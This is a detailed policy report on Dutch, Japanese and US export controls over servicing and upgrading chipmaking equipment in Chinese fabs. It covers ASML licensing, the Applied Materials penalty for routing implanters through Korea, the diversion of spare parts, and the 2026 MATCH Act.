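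A freeze on upgrades would do much more harm in a weak memory market than in a shortage. During the shortage that began in late 2025, even a fab with old technology could sell its chips at a profit. Prices then fell across all NAND products in November 2026, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027.

Samsung and SK Hynix have already lost market share in China. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. According to 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), Reuters linked the losses to regulatory obstacles that had kept the two companies from converting their fabs. YMTC was also expanding rapidly, and Chinese customers have political reasons to buy from it, so the obstacles probably explain only part of the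 change. To that extent, limits on the Korean fabs have helped a Chinese company that the United States was trying to hold back.

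## The Netherlands and Japan: licenses for allied service work

Repairing an ASML scanner at a Chinese fab usually depends on Dutch as well as American law. Since September 2023, the Netherlands has required licenses to export its most advanced chipmaking machines and the special parts, software and technical knowledge needed to service them. Japan introduced its own equipment controls in July 2023. Neither country adopted the American policy of refusing nearly all service at advanced Chinese-owned fabs, and American officials spent much of 2024 trying to change that.

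### Which machines the Dutch order covers

The Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, first published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* in June 2023. The order requires companies to get a license from the trade minister before exporting listed chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands to places outside the European Union. It defines equipment to include software, technology, and specially designed parts and accessories, so much service work needed a license from the start, although none of the order's articles mentions maintenance or repair.

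A deep ultraviolet scanner is on the 2023 list if its smallest printable feature, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25, is 45 nm or less and its overlay is 1.50 nm or less. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35 can print 36 nm features. A dry scanner, which has air instead of water between the lens and the wafer, reaches an NA of about 0.93 and prints 52 nm features. The feature-size limit therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, and the overlay limit separates newer immersion scanners from older ones. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the NXT:2000i and later models already needed a Dutch license before the order was extended.

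ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines did not need a Dutch export license. The United States restricted them itself in October 2023, arguing that they contained American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. The American measure applied to a limited number of Chinese companies, according to van Gerven in *Official confirms US wants servicing of Chinese chip gear restricted*.

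On September 7, 2024, the Netherlands extended its order to immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) also added the software and technology for these machines. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one to ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The extension did not necessarily reduce exports to China, because it mainly changed which government made the licensing decision.

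The thresholds do not match ASML's advertised figures exactly. At launch, ASML advertised an overlay of 1.2 nm for the NXT:1980Di, which would have put it on the 2023 list. The order uses each machine's maximum overlay value, so the advertised figure probably came from a different kind of measurement. The much older NXT:1950i, with an overlay of about 3 nm, seems to be outside the order, so a spare part designed only for it would need no Dutch license.

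### Which repairs need a Dutch license

In the autumn of 2024, the Dutch government explained how the order applies to service. The foreign ministry said ASML needed a license to provide spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold in China, including the two newly listed models (Taipei Times, 2024). In written answers to the Dutch lower house, Trade Minister Reinette Klever said the order controls service by controlling exports of specially designed parts, software and technology (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen*, 2024).

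Whether a part needs a license depends on its design and on the machine it is for. A wafer stage built for an NXT:2000i has needed one since September 2023, and a stage built for an NXT:1980i since September 2024. A standard valve that fits many kinds of machine does not need one, even if the scanner cannot run without it. The American end-use control on advanced fabs is much broader, since it covers standard parts too.

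Under the Dutch order, software specially designed for the development, production or use of a listed scanner needs a license. The order does not distinguish between an update that fixes a fault and one that improves overlay, so ASML may need a license for either.

The Dutch order's list of items that need a license does not include an engineer's labor. An engineer who flies to China and tightens a loose connection has probably exported nothing on the list. But a difficult repair usually requires special diagnostic software, a service manual or advice to the fab's staff, and each of these can count as controlled software or technology. In January 2025 the government gave the order an additional legal basis in the Strategic Services Act. The explanatory note described this change as legal tidying-up, and the list still contained only equipment, parts, software and technology.

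One exemption makes the rules on technical advice less certain. Since September 2024 the order has followed the general notes to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with possible military uses. One note exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine whose export the authorities have approved. This could let ASML give routine advice on any scanner that left the Netherlands with a license. It is less clear how the note applies to scanners that ASML sold before they needed a license, including most of the NXT:1980i machines in China.

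The Dutch order does not name specific customers. An exporter must identify the recipient and the end user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the customer will do with the item. Klever said officials judge each application by the type of goods, the stated use and the user. Exports to SMIC's 7 nm fab and to a fab making car chips therefore face the same license requirement, but officials may decide the applications differently. The minister can attach conditions to a license, or revoke it for reasons of foreign or security policy. The Dutch government could therefore stop most of ASML's service at a particular fab without passing a new law.

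ASML's licenses probably cover many shipments over a fixed period. Officials expected only 24 applications when the order began and about 20 a year after that, and they expected the 2024 extension to add nine at first and then five a year. These numbers are far too low for ASML to be applying separately for every spare part. ASML also usually delivers parts within a day, so it could not wait for a new decision each time. The application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, offers two types of license and lets a company submit a trial application before it commits to a sale.

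### A Dutch rule for upgrades

On April 1, 2025, the Netherlands began to control some upgrades directly. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added a license requirement for equipment designed or modified to raise a listed scanner's hourly wafer output by at least 1%, measured over any period of time. Press reports of a 1% limit on ASML's work in China probably come from this rule. The rule does not ban such equipment, so if ASML cannot make these improvements at all, that is because of how officials decide license applications.

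The speed package that ASML sold for the NXT:1950i in 2011 raised output by 14%, so the same package for a listed scanner would clearly need a license. Cymer's longer-lived laser chamber, which is hard to classify under the American rules, would fall below the Dutch threshold. If changing the chamber stops a scanner for one day in every 225, the scanner loses 0.44% of its time. A chamber that lasts a third longer would cut that loss to 0.33%, so the scanner would process only about 0.1% more wafers over the year. The chamber could still need a license as a specially designed part, but an official could use the gain in output to help decide whether it was an upgrade.

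The order sets no similar threshold for overlay improvements. ASML would generally need special parts or software to make them, and those already require a license. The 2025 changes also covered certain instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and software that optimizes the patterns on photomasks for deep ultraviolet scanners. Both can help a fab make finer chips without changing the scanner.

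In November 2025 the newer immersion scanners, those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the older class and the 1% rule in the Dutch order. That order covers only exports from the Netherlands, which matters for parts made elsewhere in Europe. Zeiss, for example, makes ASML's lenses in Germany. If it sent a lens element for an older scanner such as the NXT:1980i straight to China, the Dutch order would not apply, although Germany could require its own license.

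### The American request to stop servicing key components

Before the first order took effect, the press was already reporting that the Netherlands might restrict service. In July 2023 Tom's Hardware's *ASML Faces Even Stricter Dutch and U.S. Controls*, citing Bloomberg, reported that ASML would need permission to service, repair and supply parts for both its dry and immersion scanners in China. The order did require a license for special parts, but it did not cover dry scanners or require a license for repair work as such.

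On March 27, 2024, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said publicly that American officials were asking allies to stop their companies from servicing certain advanced machines under existing contracts. Dutch and Japanese companies faced no service ban at the time, according to TrendForce's *US Reportedly Targets Key Chip Manufacturing Equipment* (2024).

Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* reported that Estevez saw no point in restricting routine service work that Chinese companies could do themselves. He said the United States was "pushing for not servicing of those key components", but did not name the components.

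The distinction makes economic sense because a ban on routine work would cost ASML income while the fab's own technicians kept the machines running. If ASML stopped replacing parts that nobody in China could make or repair, each scanner would stop working when one of those parts failed. Estevez's proposal was therefore closer to gradually shutting down advanced fabs than to keeping their technology at its current level.

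A rule based on this distinction would need regular revision as Chinese engineers learned to do more. A list of key components written in 2024 would probably have included wafer stages. But the unofficial scanner upgrades reported in 2025 suggest that Chinese fabs can get a stage installed without ASML, even if no Chinese company can make one. A useful list would therefore need separate entries for supplying a component and installing it.

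When a reporter asked whether the Netherlands and other allies had the legal power to impose such limits, Estevez said officials were still working through the question. The Dutch minister could already refuse or revoke licenses for special parts, software and technology. The Netherlands would probably have needed a new rule to stop an engineer from doing a job that involved none of these.

On the day Estevez spoke, Chinese Commerce Minister Wang Wentao met the Dutch trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, and China urged the Netherlands to let its companies fulfill their contracts with Chinese customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Tells Netherlands to Continue Servicing Chip Tools, Pushes Back on Controls* (2024).

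Estevez was due to meet Dutch officials on April 8. The day before, Sterling (2024) predicted in *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports* that the Dutch government would avoid a blanket decision but would be slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests and quick to deny them. Such a policy could restrict service considerably without any announcement, and it would be very hard for outsiders to detect because the government does not publish its decisions on individual licenses.

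### Repairs without American content

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said on April 17, 2024 that there was currently no reason the company could not service the machines it had sold in China, according to Reuters' *ASML executives expect Chinese demand to remain strong* (2024). In an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, he said of a limited number of systems, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content". He said ASML could install and service everything else it had sold.

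ASML's options for a repair at a restricted fab depend on where the broken part comes from. ASML can replace a Dutch-made part if the Dutch government allows it. To replace an American part, ASML also needs an American license, which officials would probably refuse.

Many parts contain components from several countries, and for these the law is more complicated than Wennink's summary. The United States does not normally claim authority over a foreign-made item going to China unless controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. Suppose a Dutch-built wafer stage for an NXT:2000i costs €1 million and includes a controlled American sensor worth €100,000. The stage is only 10% American, so ASML could send it with a Dutch license alone. If only the sensor failed, ASML would need an American license to send a replacement by itself. Without that license, it might have to replace the whole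 stage, at ten times the cost. ASML could also avoid American content altogether in these repairs, which is what Wennink's words suggest.

The light source is the hardest part to explain, because Cymer's laser chambers are American and wear out within months. If SMIC's advanced fabs had lost all access to American chambers in October 2022, the chambers in many of their scanners should have worn out by the following summer. Yet SMIC introduced a more advanced process in 2025. The fabs may have had chambers in stock or bought them through intermediaries, or ASML may have had an American license for some of this work. Some of the scanners may also have used lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company whose light sources work with ASML's machines.

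### After the August 2024 forecast

In late August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to restrict ASML's service in China. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML's licenses to maintain its best immersion scanners and supply their spare parts would expire at the end of the year, and that the government would not renew them. The United States had reportedly threatened to use its foreign direct product rule to stop the service if the Netherlands and Japan did not do so voluntarily.

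The general halt that this report seemed to predict did not happen. The government extended its order to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i the following week. This confused some observers, and on September 10 the foreign ministry indicated that it planned no further restrictions on service. Klever told parliament in October that requiring licenses did not mean the government would stop granting them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), two members asked how many licenses for parts in China were in force and how many would expire that year, but Klever declined to answer.

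The United States did not carry out its reported threat either. When it extended its export controls to more foreign-made parts in December 2024, it generally exempted suppliers in the Netherlands and Japan. The next Dutch rule changes, in 2025, covered upgrades and additional equipment but did not ban maintenance.

ASML continued to service machines in China after the licenses were supposed to lapse. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported that it was still doing so in December 2025. A month earlier, ASML had told the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur (2025) that it exported only machines and parts that needed no license or had a valid Dutch one. In June 2026 the new Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned that a proposed American law could prevent companies from maintaining machines they had already delivered. His warning suggests that Dutch policy had not already ended that work.

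It is unclear whether any individual licenses lapsed at the end of 2024. The government could have renewed some, refused others and put tighter conditions on the rest. ASML's continued presence in China rules out a complete ban, but it does not show that every fab received the same service as before.

### Japan's controls and its toolmakers

On July 23, 2023, Japan began requiring licenses to export 23 additional types of chipmaking equipment. They include machines for cleaning, deposition, annealing (heating wafers to change their properties), lithography, etching and inspection. Companies can use a simpler procedure for exports to about 40 countries and territories, but not to China. The trade ministry, METI, said the controls were meant to prevent military use and were not aimed at any particular country.

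Japanese law, like Dutch law, regulates exports of listed goods and transfers of the technology for using them. A spare part can need a license if the part itself is on the list, and technical help can need one if it passes on controlled knowledge. Japan's 2023 equipment controls did not include a general ban on repairs. METI's treatment of a particular spare part or software update is harder to determine because its decisions on individual licenses are not public.

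Japan's position matters because its companies supply machines that ASML does not. Tokyo Electron makes deposition, etching and cleaning machines, and it is the main supplier of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure. A fab needs the coating and developing machines for every layer it prints, so a breakdown can idle a working scanner. Nikon makes immersion scanners that compete with ASML's older models. Canon's scanners mostly print coarser layers, so losing support for them would do less to limit a fab's production of its most advanced chips.

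All three companies could legally keep servicing machines in China, subject to Japanese licenses and to American rules on any American parts. It is unclear how much work each company still did at SMIC's and YMTC's advanced fabs in 2026.

### Case-by-case licensing and the American objection

The table below compares the main rules for service at an advanced, Chinese-owned fab.

| | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
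|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | License for parts specially designed for listed machines | License for listed parts | License for any American part |
| Software | License if specially designed for a listed machine | License if listed | License for any American software |
| Engineers | No license for labor alone, but technical knowledge may need one | No general ban on repairs, but technical help may need a license | License for some work by Americans, with an exemption for many employees of American and allied companies |
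| Named customers | None in the order; officials check the end user | None in the 2023 equipment controls; officials check the end user | Entity List, in addition to rules on advanced fabs |
| Usual approach | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

The Dutch government gives both legal and practical reasons for its approach. Minister Sjoerdsma said in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that under EU law, export controls apply equally to all countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban. He called the Dutch approach surgical, meaning that it targets specific security risks. When the first order came out, the minister at the time said that precise rules would address the most important weaknesses without unnecessary disruption to chipmaking (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional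 export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

Japan's controls have a similar justification. METI said it was concerned about military use. Because officials review each application, they can refuse sales that carry this risk while allowing companies to supply fabs that make ordinary chips.

Some Dutch politicians also doubted that the United States was applying its rules fairly. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament, asked Klever why American companies could still sell advanced etching machines to China after the United States had pressed the Netherlands to stop EUV exports. He claimed that the United States restricted etching machines only after Dutch companies asked for equal treatment. Klever would not discuss talks with other governments, but she said a level playing field was important. By 2024 American officials could make the same complaint about the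 Netherlands and Japan, because American toolmakers had lost service work at advanced Chinese fabs that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still do.

The main American objection is that case-by-case licensing leaves a gap. A fab making 7 nm chips needs machines from several countries, so American restrictions limit it less if allied engineers maintain the rest of its equipment. SMIC's progress after 2022 supports this argument. The Dutch government responds that it can refuse a license when the risk is too high, and that each country should decide its own policy. It opposes the 2026 American bill, which Sjoerdsma said went much too far (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

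The Dutch system could be as strict as the American one, since officials could refuse every application from an advanced fab. The two approaches differ most when officials are unsure what a machine will be used for. An NXT:1980i can print 28 nm chips one week and 7 nm chips the next. If a fab says it needs a new stage for 28 nm production and nobody can check, officials working under a presumption of denial will refuse the license, while officials reviewing case by case may grant it. To judge the size of the gap, outsiders would need to know how many service licenses the Netherlands and Japan have granted for fabs that can make advanced chips, and under what conditions.

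## Applied Materials and the trade in parts: enforcement

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending chipmaking equipment to SMIC through South Korea without American licenses. The case involved equipment for new machines rather than servicing, but it shows how a supplier can violate export controls when it splits a job between countries. BIS could reconstruct the shipments because they were large, expensive and well recorded, whereas spare parts, software and advice leave much less evidence.

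### How the implanters reached SMIC

The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how parts of it conduct electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company normally sent these modules directly to the customer's site, where engineers joined them to an enclosure and an automation unit made in Asia and shipped from Singapore.

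In spring 2020 the company's trade-compliance staff expected new restrictions on some Chinese customers and began discussing a route through Korea. After SMIC ordered an implanter, workers in Gloucester would start building it. They would then ship the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary, which would complete the assembly, test the modules and send them to China.

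On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC certain equipment, including implanters. The next day a managing director told employees "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, and the first modules left Korea in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied Materials had sent modules for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, which brought the total to 56 violations and $126 million.

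Applied Materials was meanwhile asking BIS for licenses to ship implanters directly from Massachusetts. It did not wait for BIS to answer because it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors, and it estimated that the implanter business was worth $112–150 million a year. SMIC was also pressing the company, telling it that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of SMIC's Beijing subsidiaries.

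The shipments therefore helped SMIC expand more than they helped it maintain its existing lines. SMIC had bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, and many were still running in 2026, but none of the 56 charges concerned maintenance of those machines.

### When a machine built in two countries is American

The compliance staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment and so made it foreign. Customs officials use that test to decide where a product comes from, but it is not in the American export rules. The staff gave most weight to the hours of labor in Korea. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC automatically, and employees overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment passed their checklist. One type of module sat in storage in Korea and went on to China unaltered.

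BIS concluded that the equipment remained of US origin because production had begun in the United States to fill an order from SMIC, and almost every part had come from Gloucester, including parts made in other countries. The de minimis threshold did not apply, because it covers only foreign-made products. BIS treated the company's reading of the rules as a mistake rather than a pretense, although executives had clearly chosen the Korean route to avoid losing a customer. The company admitted the conduct.

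Under the decision, a machine can contain American parts and still count as foreign-made. BIS relied on the fact that "little or no" material had reached Korea from anywhere but the United States, and it did not say how much material from elsewhere would have made the implanters foreign-made. If Applied Materials had bought half the parts in Asia and built implanters in Korea for all its customers, they would probably have been foreign-made. A company that buys a fifth of its parts in Asia cannot tell from the order whether its machines are.

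The same reasoning probably covers repairs. Before 2021 the Korean site mainly refurbished old implanters. If it rebuilt a worn American module with parts from Massachusetts, the module would presumably stay American however long the work took. The enclosure and automation unit from Singapore were outside American jurisdiction at the time. Parts of the same implanter could therefore fall under different rules, so a supplier had to know where each part came from before replacing it.

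### Following a spare part to the fab

Suppose an American company receives an order from a Chinese fab for a replacement power supply for an etching machine.

| Step | What the supplier can see | What a regulator can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The part, the quantity and the machine it is supposedly for | Nothing, unless the supplier applies for a license | Whether the old part really failed |
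| Classification | The part's design, origin and content | The supplier's conclusion, if it has to declare one | A mistake that nobody reviews |
| Customer check | The buyer's name, address and stated use | The same, plus any intelligence on the fab | What the fab really makes |
| Shipment | The delivery address | The export declaration, if the law requires one | Later journeys inside China |
| Installation | The engineer's report, if its own engineer does the work | Nothing directly | Which machine got the part, if the fab's staff fit it |
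| Record | Invoices, service reports and machine data | Whatever it obtains in an investigation | Anything nobody wrote down |

Applied Materials failed at classification. It knew exactly who the customer was and where the modules were going, but applied the wrong test.

Checking customers is difficult even for a careful supplier. ASML told Nieuwsuur in 2025 that suppliers cannot judge for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker should come under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. Governments also find this difficult. In April 2026, BIS restricted shipments to two Hua Hong facilities that officials believed might make China's most advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. One of the two was not listed on the company's website and was apparently still under construction.

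A part that is already in China can reach a restricted fab without crossing a border again. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* describes how the Chinese branch of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all were flowmeters and pressure transmitters for a new fab. They cost about $3,200 each on average and were too ordinary to appear on the American control list, but SMIC was on the Entity List, so every item needed a license. Exyte's staff did not realize that American law covered a sale from one company in China to another. Exyte later investigated the deliveries, voluntarily reported them to BIS, and paid $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods.

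When an engineer makes a service visit, the employer knows who traveled and usually gets a report on the work. A regulator may see nothing, because no customs form records an engineer's labor. The engineer sees more than anyone else outside the fab, including whether somebody has modified the machine. If the fab's own technicians do the repair with advice from the supplier, the supplier has to rely on what they tell it.

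Exporters must keep their records for five years. These records were decisive in the Applied Materials case, because BIS used the company's internal emails to show what employees had known and when. Investigators would have far less evidence from a reseller that does its business by telephone.

### Software, telephone calls and former employees

A crated module is the easiest of these things to control because it has a serial number, it passes through customs, and someone has to install it. Even if it disappears after delivery, the supplier can prove what it sent and to whom.

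A software file can reach China in seconds without passing through customs. But the supplier's server can record who downloaded it, and the supplier can issue a license key that works on only one machine. Without such a key, a fab that is allowed to have the file could copy it for one that isn't, and the server would record only the original download.

Telephone calls are even harder to investigate, because phone records show that two people spoke and for how long, but not whether an engineer explained how to clear an error message or how to improve overlay. An investigator would need a recording, written messages or an account from someone on the call.

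A former employee may pass on knowledge without any transfer that anyone could log. If the US-person control does not apply to the engineer, the supplier has to rely on employment contracts and trade-secret law. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) mentions a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. Such a case is much easier to win if the former employees copied files than if they relied on remembered experience.

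In an interview reposted in AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us*, ASML's chief executive responded to reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered its EUV scanners. He said that reverse-engineering requires a machine to study, and that China has no EUV scanner. That argument doesn't apply to DUV scanners, because Chinese fabs have many of them.

### Letters, inspections and informants

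BIS can impose a new license requirement on particular companies by writing to them. A letter takes effect much faster than a regulation and can name a single building. In 2022, BIS wrote to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced Chinese fabs, then later turned those restrictions into general rules. It used letters again for the Hua Hong facilities in 2026. The Standard notes that under the Trump administration, restrictions imposed by letter have not always become regulations.

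A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so Hua Hong might have been able to buy similar machines from foreign or Chinese suppliers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the 2026 letters would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The Applied Materials case gives his concern some support. BIS read the 2020 letter as covering the Korean shipments, but the company immediately responded to the letter by hurrying to set them up.

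American officials can also visit a fab to check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. In China they need the government's consent, and since 2022 BIS has been willing to restrict companies if it is prevented from inspecting them for too long. These visits work better for whole machines than for parts. An inspector can read the serial number on an implanter, but to find a particular sensor inside a scanner, someone would have to stop the scanner and open it.

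Employees often know about problems that an inspector cannot see. The settlement requires Applied Materials to keep an anonymous hotline that its staff anywhere in the world can reach by telephone or email. The hotline need only be offered in English, which is a drawback if the person who notices something is a warehouse worker in Korea or a field engineer in China. Reports go to the company, so the hotline does little good if senior managers already support the shipments.

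### What a fine can deter

BIS fined Applied Materials twice the value of the equipment, which the agency says is the most the law allows. The compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work for the company.

How well a fine of this size deters violations depends on the chance of being caught. As a rough illustration, assume that 40% of the equipment's price was profit. The $126 million of shipments would then have earned about $50 million, a fifth of the fine, so breaking the law would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was below 20%. This leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. A large toolmaker with years of records in the United States could reasonably expect the chance to be above 20%, while a small parts dealer in China with no American assets might expect it to be close to zero.

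BIS also imposed a three-year ban on exports by the company but suspended it. BIS can activate the ban if the company does not pay or does not complete two audits of its exports to China, covering 2026 and 2027. Activating it would be hard, because a ban would be disastrous for Applied Materials, which earned about 90% of its revenue abroad during the period of the violations. It would also cut off fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere from American parts for their Applied Materials machines.

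The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last shipment. It may deter other suppliers, but SMIC kept the implanters and could use them throughout that time.

### Companies owned by listed firms

After SMIC joined the Entity List, Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC affiliates that the list did not name, and BIS did not charge it for doing so.

In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. If SMIC held 51% of a new joint venture, for example, suppliers would have to treat the venture as listed. Stakes held by several listed companies count together, so holdings of 30% and 25% would also be enough. The rule makes it harder to escape a listing by setting up a new subsidiary. However, suppliers have to find out who owns each customer, and a listed company could still avoid the rule by reducing its stake to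 49%.

The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries. In December 2026 the rule was still suspended, but it was due to return within weeks unless BIS postponed it again.

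Reinstating the suspended rule would change little for advanced Chinese fabs, which already need licenses for American parts regardless of who owns the fabs. It would matter more to unlisted subsidiaries that make older chips. They can buy many American spares freely while the suspension lasts, and might pass some on to their parent companies.

### Diverted parts and moved machines

One of the few public cases of diverted lithography parts involves Russia. In September 2024 Dutch media reported that at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had entered the country since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite sanctions. The machines named in the reports were old PAS 5500 models. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024), ministers said they could not confirm the number or contents of the shipments, but acknowledged that strategic goods were still reaching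 Russia. Their data were not detailed enough to count the parts.

This is a discouraging precedent for a service ban on China. Although the Dutch government was working closely with its allies to track sanctions evasion, it could not say how many parts had got through. Chinese fabs reportedly used similar channels to buy scanner components on the secondary market.

Diversion inside one company, from an unrestricted fab to a restricted one, is harder to document. Neither the Applied Materials order nor the Exyte order involves such a transfer, and public evidence does not show how often Chinese companies make them. A fab would struggle to move a whole scanner unnoticed if the maker still services it, but a spare valve is small enough to carry in a bag.

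Suppliers can look for fabs that order too many parts. Suppose a permitted fab normally needs 20 of a certain part each year and begins ordering 30, so that it can pass ten to a restricted sister fab. If parts fail at random, an honest fab would need 30 or more in only about 2% of years, so the supplier should question the order. A fab that passed on only five would be hard to spot, because an honest fab would need 25 or more in about 16% of years. Asking for each broken part back would work better, since the serial number shows which machine it came from.

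### Disabling a machine remotely

A toolmaker could enforce restrictions through the machine itself by requiring a license key that expires unless the maker renews it, locking the diagnostic software so that only its own engineers can use it, or sending a command that stops the machine. An expired key or a stop command could shut down a fab, while locked diagnostics would slow repairs but leave a working machine running.

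In the best-known claim of this kind, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely shut off the EUV scanners it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post carried the story as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said in an earlier interview that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but he did not confirm a remote switch.

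ASML has described its monitoring of these machines in more detail. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company he was concerned that an EUV scanner might have reached China. ASML responded with a document that Hawkins and Leonard reviewed for *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. The document listed 314 EUV scanners in operation and 26 out of service, none of them in China. According to the document, customers cannot move a scanner without ASML's help, and ASML automatically detects any loss of connection to one. Detecting a lost connection does not imply that ASML can switch the scanner off.

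The dispute also shows how hard it is to settle such an accusation. American officials told Hawkins and Leonard that ASML had shipped equipment for transporting EUV scanners to China, but would not show any proof, and ASML denied it. In July the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that point (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). A government should expect much more uncertainty about small parts, given this much argument over a few hundred machines that each weigh about 180 tonnes.

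There is no public evidence that ASML has built a similar remote shut-off into the DUV scanners it sold to Chinese fabs, or that it has ever used one there. Lithos Graphien's idea of using a remote update to make a scanner less accurate is technically plausible. A fab worried about such interference could disconnect its scanners from outside networks. It would lose remote diagnosis, and ASML might notice the lost connection, but the scanners could keep printing until something broke.

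## The MATCH Act: the 2026 bill on servicing

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan a few months to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the United States would impose those limits on Dutch and Japanese companies. The first versions, from April 2026, would have barred foreign companies from servicing machines at every Chinese-owned fab making advanced chips. The version awaiting a vote in December reportedly requires only a license for service, so its effect would depend on how American officials decide license applications.

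### From two bills to the defense bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House as H.R. 8170 on April 2, 2026, with ten cosponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on April 13. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. By then, the White House and industry had raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools, Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

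The sponsors then tried to attach the act to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner offered a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). A version that American Compass calls stronger went into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. On December 8, the negotiators published their compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It includes the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security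 and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). On December 9, the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

The table compares the versions. The last column relies on Faisal's secondhand account of the negotiations, so it is less certain than the others.

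| | H.R. 8170 (April) | S. 4281 (April) | House amendment (June) | Defense bill (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service at covered fabs | License, with a policy of denial | License, with a policy of denial | License, with no clear policy | American permission, not a ban |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Companies covered whatever they make | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and many partners | The same | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Chinese toolmakers | Unclear |
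| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear |
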